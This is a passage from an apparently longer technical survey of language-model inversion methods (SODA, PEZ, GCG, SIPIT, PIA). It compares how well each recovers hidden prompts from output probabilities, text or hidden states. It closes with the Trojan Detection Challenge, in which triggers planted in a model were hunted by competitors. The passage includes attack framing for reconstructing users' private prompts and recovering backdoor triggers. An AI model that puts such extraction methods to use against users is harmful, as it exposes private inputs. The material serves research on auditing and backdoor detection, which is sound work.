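When SODA was given one token of output text, 98.2% of the matches it returned produced that token but were not the original input. With 50 tokens, every match it returned was the original input, though it recovered only 16.5% of the inputs. That much text is apparently enough to identify a short input, but it gives the optimizer little guidance for finding that input.

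*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) helps explain why a full set of scores works so well. It shows that the next-token probabilities contain the information in the final hidden state. A model computes its scores by multiplying that hidden state by a fixed matrix. Taking the logarithms of the probabilities and subtracting one of them from the others cancels the softmax normalization and leaves linear equations in the hidden state. If the hidden state has d numbers, d independent equations are enough to recover it.

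The final hidden state almost always identifies the prompt. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves this for standard transformers that start with random weights and train for any finite number of gradient descent steps. For two different prompts, the squared distance between their final hidden states is a very smooth function of the model's weights. A function of this type is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues construct weights for which the distance isn't zero, so the second case must hold. They then show that training almost surely doesn't move the weights into that set. The guarantee fails if, for example, somebody deliberately gives two tokens the same embedding.

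They also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts in each of several models and found no two with the same final hidden state. The hidden states stayed distinct even for 10,000 prompts that all led to the same next token, "dog", so prompts that produce the same greedy output can still differ inside the model.

The theorem assumes exact real numbers, but computers round them, so a stored hidden state has limited capacity, as a soft prompt vector does. At 16 bits per number, the final hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B has too few bits to distinguish every possible prompt of 3,900 tokens, so some prompts must share a hidden state. For short prompts, which are far below this limit, the harder problem is finding the input, and the theorem doesn't make that easy.

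Using more output can also improve recovery. Nazir and colleagues trained a separate model to reconstruct a hidden prompt from the probabilities. For Llama 2 Chat, it recovered 24.3% of held-out instructions exactly from one output token. A version trained on 32 output tokens recovered 51.1% when it received 64. Nazir and colleagues suggest that some parts of a prompt affect the output only later.

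### How SODA works

SODA searches for each input separately. It needs the model's weights and the length of the input, but no training data. When the output probabilities are available, its loss is the distance between the candidate's next-token probabilities and the recorded ones. When only the output text is available, the loss at each output position is the highest token probability minus the target token's probability.

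The text loss reaches zero when every target token ranks first, so it fits greedy decoding better than the token-forcing loss does. In the made-up example from the discussion of exact match, prompt A, which works, has a text loss of 0, and prompt B, which fails, has a text loss of 0.05, though the token-forcing loss is lower for prompt B.

On TinyStories-33M, SODA runs as follows.

1. Give every vocabulary token a score of zero at every input position.
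2. Turn the scores into relaxed token weights with a softmax at temperature 0.05, and run the model on the blended embeddings.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores, and update them with a modified Adam optimizer.
4. Multiply every score by 0.9.
5. Take the top-scoring token at each position and run the model on this hard prompt. Stop if its loss is practically zero.
6. Every 50 steps, reset Adam's running averages to zero. Every 1,500 steps, also replace the scores with small random numbers.

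The decay in step 4 reduces an update's effect to a tenth after 22 steps, so the search can drop a token it previously favored. The low temperature still lets the search settle on one token. If one token scores 1 and the rest score 0, that token gets 99.99% of the weight.

SODA takes larger steps because it omits a correction from Adam. Adam tracks running averages of the gradient and its square, and normally corrects them for having started at zero. Without the correction, under SODA's settings and a steady gradient, the first step after a reset is 1.4 times the learning rate, and the twelfth is about 3 times.

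The decay, the resets and the change to Adam matter more than the relaxation. The full method recovered 79.5% of random inputs of one to ten tokens. Success fell to 20.0% without the decay, 44.2% without the resets and 45.5% with Adam's usual bias correction. With none of the three changes, optimizing relaxed token weights recovered 23.4%, about the same as the 24.6% from optimizing ordinary embeddings.

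Success also depends heavily on the input's length. The table shows the percentage of random inputs that SODA recovered from the scores for a single output token. SODA ran for up to 100,000 steps, with settings tuned for each model.

| Model | Vocabulary | 2 tokens | 4 tokens | 6 tokens | 8 tokens | 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-33M | 50,257 | 100.0 | 99.4 | 95.9 | 66.0 | 13.6 |
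| GPT-2 Small | 50,257 | 99.3 | 97.3 | 76.2 | 12.9 | 0.2 |
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 100.0 | 98.9 | 71.4 | 10.6 | 0.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 151,936 | 96.2 | 87.2 | 35.2 | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 151,936 | 99.6 | 74.1 | 14.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

GPT-2 XL has almost 18 times as many parameters as GPT-2 Small but is about as easy to invert. The Qwen models are harder, probably in part because their vocabularies are three times as large.

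Natural text is easier to recover than random tokens. On TinyStories-33M, SODA recovered 95.7% of excerpts from children's stories and 87.6% of excerpts from Reddit comments. With 100 random starts in parallel, it recovered some sentences as long as 17 tokens.

### PEZ and other optimizers on the same task

*GPT, But Backwards* compares SODA with several earlier methods on the 10,000 random inputs. One of them is PIA, which Qu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models*. PIA keeps the optimized vectors near real tokens and then tests candidate tokens. The table gives the percentage of exact recoveries.

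| Method | From all scores for one output token | From the text of 25 output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| SODA | 79.5 | 3.6 |
| PIA | 19.7 | 0.0 |
| PEZ | 14.1 | 0.9 |
| GCG | 11.8 | 1.7 |
| ARCA | 10.1 | 1.6 |
| Trained inversion model | 3.9 | 0.5 |

A method that recovered every one-token input and nothing longer would score 10%, so PEZ, GCG and ARCA all score low. But PEZ beats GCG when the probabilities are available, whereas GCG beat PEZ in Zou and colleagues' forcing test. This comparison is also fairer to PEZ than that test, because the researchers tuned each method on separate inputs and gave the searches similar maximum running times: 100,000 steps for PEZ and 700 steps of 700 candidates for GCG. When only text is available, GCG scores higher than PEZ, but their margins of error meet.

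The paper's explanation is that gradients at continuous inputs are more useful than gradients at real tokens, the only kind GCG and ARCA use. That can't explain PEZ's lead, because PEZ also computes its gradients at real tokens. PEZ may do better here because of the loss. In the A-B-C example, PEZ kept leaving the best token because the gradient there wasn't zero. When the task is to recover an input from its probabilities, the right prompt has zero loss and, for any smooth distance measure, zero gradient. This version of PEZ used plain gradient steps, so it would stay at the right prompt once it got there.

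Ordinary soft prompt optimization did better than PEZ. It optimized the embeddings with Adam and projected them onto the nearest tokens only once, at the end. It recovered 24.6% of the inputs, which is about the same as recovering every input of one or two tokens and half of those with three. The two methods used different optimizers, so the timing of projection doesn't explain the whole gap, but the result shows that projecting once can work on this task.

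Counting the unknowns suggests why longer inputs are harder to recover. In TinyStories-33M, the scores for one output token depend on a final hidden state of 768 numbers. A one-vector soft prompt also has 768 numbers, so only isolated vectors are likely to match the output exactly. A ten-vector soft prompt has 7,680 unknowns but still only 768 constraints, so a continuum of soft prompts can reproduce the output, and most of them needn't be near the original tokens.

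Another test used 5,000 inputs of 15 to 24 tokens that contained made-up personal details. No method recovered a whole input. SODA put 139 of the roughly 20,000 personal tokens in the right positions, PEZ put 54 and GCG put 29.

### Recovering one token at a time from hidden states

Having a hidden state for every position makes the task far easier. In a GPT-style model, the hidden state at the third position depends only on the first three tokens. If the first two are known, a program has to test at most 50,257 candidates for the third. Recovering a 20-token prompt therefore takes about a million tests at worst.

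Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm, SIPIT, optimizes one free vector at each position to match the recorded hidden state. After every gradient step, it takes the untested token nearest to the vector and runs the model on it. If the resulting hidden state matches, SIPIT keeps the token and moves to the next position. Otherwise it rules the token out. After every 50 tests, it also moves the free vector onto the nearest untested token.

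They compared SIPIT with PEZ and with testing tokens in random order, on 100 prompts of 20 tokens for GPT-2 Small.

| Method | Accuracy | Mean time per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| SIPIT | 1.00 | 28 seconds |
| Random order | 1.00 | 3,890 seconds |
| PEZ | 0.00 | 6,133 seconds |

PEZ recovered nothing and took longer than guessing tokens blindly and checking each guess. It ran for about 250,000 steps per prompt, so it had enough time. But Nikolaou and colleagues used Algorithm 1 from the PEZ paper, which updates all positions together and so doesn't use the token-by-token structure. They also gave PEZ the same step sizes as SIPIT, which may not have suited PEZ. The result strongly supports checking tokens one at a time, but it is weaker evidence about how well a tuned PEZ would do.

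SIPIT's nearest token is often wrong at first. On Llama-3.1-8B, SIPIT tested about 0.2% of the vocabulary per position, or roughly 280 tokens, before finding the right one. Its accuracy was still 100%, because a wrong guess only adds one test.

### Searching without projection

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, also work through the prompt one position at a time, but never project during the search. Their program optimizes a free vector with Adam until its hidden state is close to the recorded one or it reaches the step limit. It then lists the nearest tokens and tests them in order with forward passes, keeping the first token that reproduces the hidden state. If none does, it keeps the nearest token.

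They tested three settings on ten-token excerpts of web text with GPT-2 Small.

| Maximum steps per token | Candidates per token | Prompts recovered exactly | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 100 | 35.0% | 9.7 seconds |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 66.9% | 15.4 seconds |
| 2,000 | 10,000 | 97.5% | 27.5 seconds |

Słowikowski and Majewski credit the longer candidate list for the rise from 66.9% to 97.5%, but the number of steps also doubled. In a separate test with the list fixed at 2,000 candidates, increasing the steps from 250 to 2,000 raised exact recovery from about 14% to 84%. Better optimization therefore seems to explain at least half of the later improvement. The longest list also covers a fifth of the vocabulary, so using it is closer to exhaustive search than to projection.

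Their description of most errors as near misses is hard to reconcile with how the program works. If the earlier tokens are right, the correct token passes the test whenever the program tries it. The first error in a prompt therefore means that either a wrong token passed first or the correct token wasn't on the list. In the second case, at the middle setting, at least 2,000 wrong tokens must have been nearer to the vector than the correct one.

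SIPIT recovered all of the same 100 prompts, compared with 73% for the middle setting and 96% for the most thorough. It took 0.65 seconds per token, against 17.8 and 30.6. SIPIT picks a real token to test at every step, but according to Nikolaou and colleagues, it moves the free vector onto a token only once every 50 tests. Słowikowski and Majewski instead describe it as projecting at every step. SIPIT is faster largely because it tests tokens along the way and can stop as soon as one matches, often long before the vector has settled.

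### Using distance to choose candidates

Qu and colleagues measured how much the check adds to nearest-token projection. They studied systems that split a model's layers among several participants, one of which could try to reconstruct a user's prompt from the hidden states it receives. In the hardest case with four participants, the attacker had to work back through 60 layers of Llama-65B.

Their method optimizes all the vectors together and penalizes each vector's squared distance from its nearest token embedding. It then goes through the positions in order. At each one, it tests the ten nearest tokens and ten more that a smaller language model predicts are likely to come next, and keeps the token whose hidden state fits best. The table shows the percentage of tokens they recovered from 150 airline reviews.

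| | Nearest token, no test | Candidates tested against hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| No distance penalty | 38.5 | 65.1 |
| Distance penalty | 54.9 | 88.4 |

Plain projection does fairly well here, recovering more than a third of the tokens without a penalty and more than half with one. Every position has a recorded hidden state, so the data constrain each vector much more tightly than one final set of probabilities would. The check adds 27 to 34 points, though some of that gain comes from the language model's suggestions.

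The suggestions help most with punctuation and words like "of", whose embeddings are easy to confuse with others. Słowikowski and Majewski's most common errors were also on tokens of this kind ("the", the comma, "and" and "of").

All three hidden-state methods use distance in embedding space to choose which tokens to test, then use the recorded hidden state to choose which one to keep. GCG also shortlists tokens and then tests them, but PEZ has no testing stage.

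The hidden-state check also exposes a mistake at the position where it happens. Probabilities at the end of a prompt can confirm a complete answer but don't show which token is wrong. In Słowikowski and Majewski's tests, the total mismatch stayed around 10⁻¹¹ for correctly recovered prompts and ended about ten orders of magnitude higher for the others, so an auditor could recognize a failed recovery without knowing the original text.

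### The Trojan Detection Challenge

A 2023 competition showed that output text is a much weaker check. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes the Trojan Detection Challenge, whose organizers planted 1,000 triggers in a language model, ten for each of 100 target strings. Competitors received all the targets and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80.

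The organizers scored the two aims separately using BLEU, a measure of word overlap that gives partial credit. The forcing score measures how closely the model's greedy output matches the target. The recovery score measures how closely each planted trigger matches the most similar trigger the competitor submitted. Both scores run from 0 to 1. These results are for a model with 1.4 billion parameters.

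| Method | Forcing the target | Recovering the planted triggers |
|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 0.052 | 0.105 |
| GBDA | 0.056 | 0.116 |
| UAT (an extension of HotFlip) | 0.030 | 0.131 |
| GCG, original code | 0.068 | 0.109 |
| ARCA | 0.358 | 0.077 |
| GCG, winning team | 0.987 | 0.167 |

The winning team got the model to produce the target outputs almost perfectly but recovered very little of the planted triggers. Random sentences similar to the known triggers would have scored 0.14 to 0.17 on recovery through accidental overlap, and PEZ scored lower than that.

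PEZ's low forcing score is weak evidence against the method, because the original GCG code did almost as badly and the winning version shows how much implementation and tuning can change a result. One team also found that searches were much faster when they started from a trigger for a different target, even an unrelated one.

SODA later recovered six of the challenge's planted triggers exactly, including "older filter then brands external", each in under 1,000 steps. But it used the model's scores from runs that included the trigger, which an auditor with only a suspicious output string doesn't have.

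Optimizing the forcing loss better wouldn't necessarily close that gap. Maloyan and colleagues found that many planted triggers were not local optima, so changing a few tokens could make the target more likely. A search for the lowest loss could therefore start at the real trigger and still return a different prompt.
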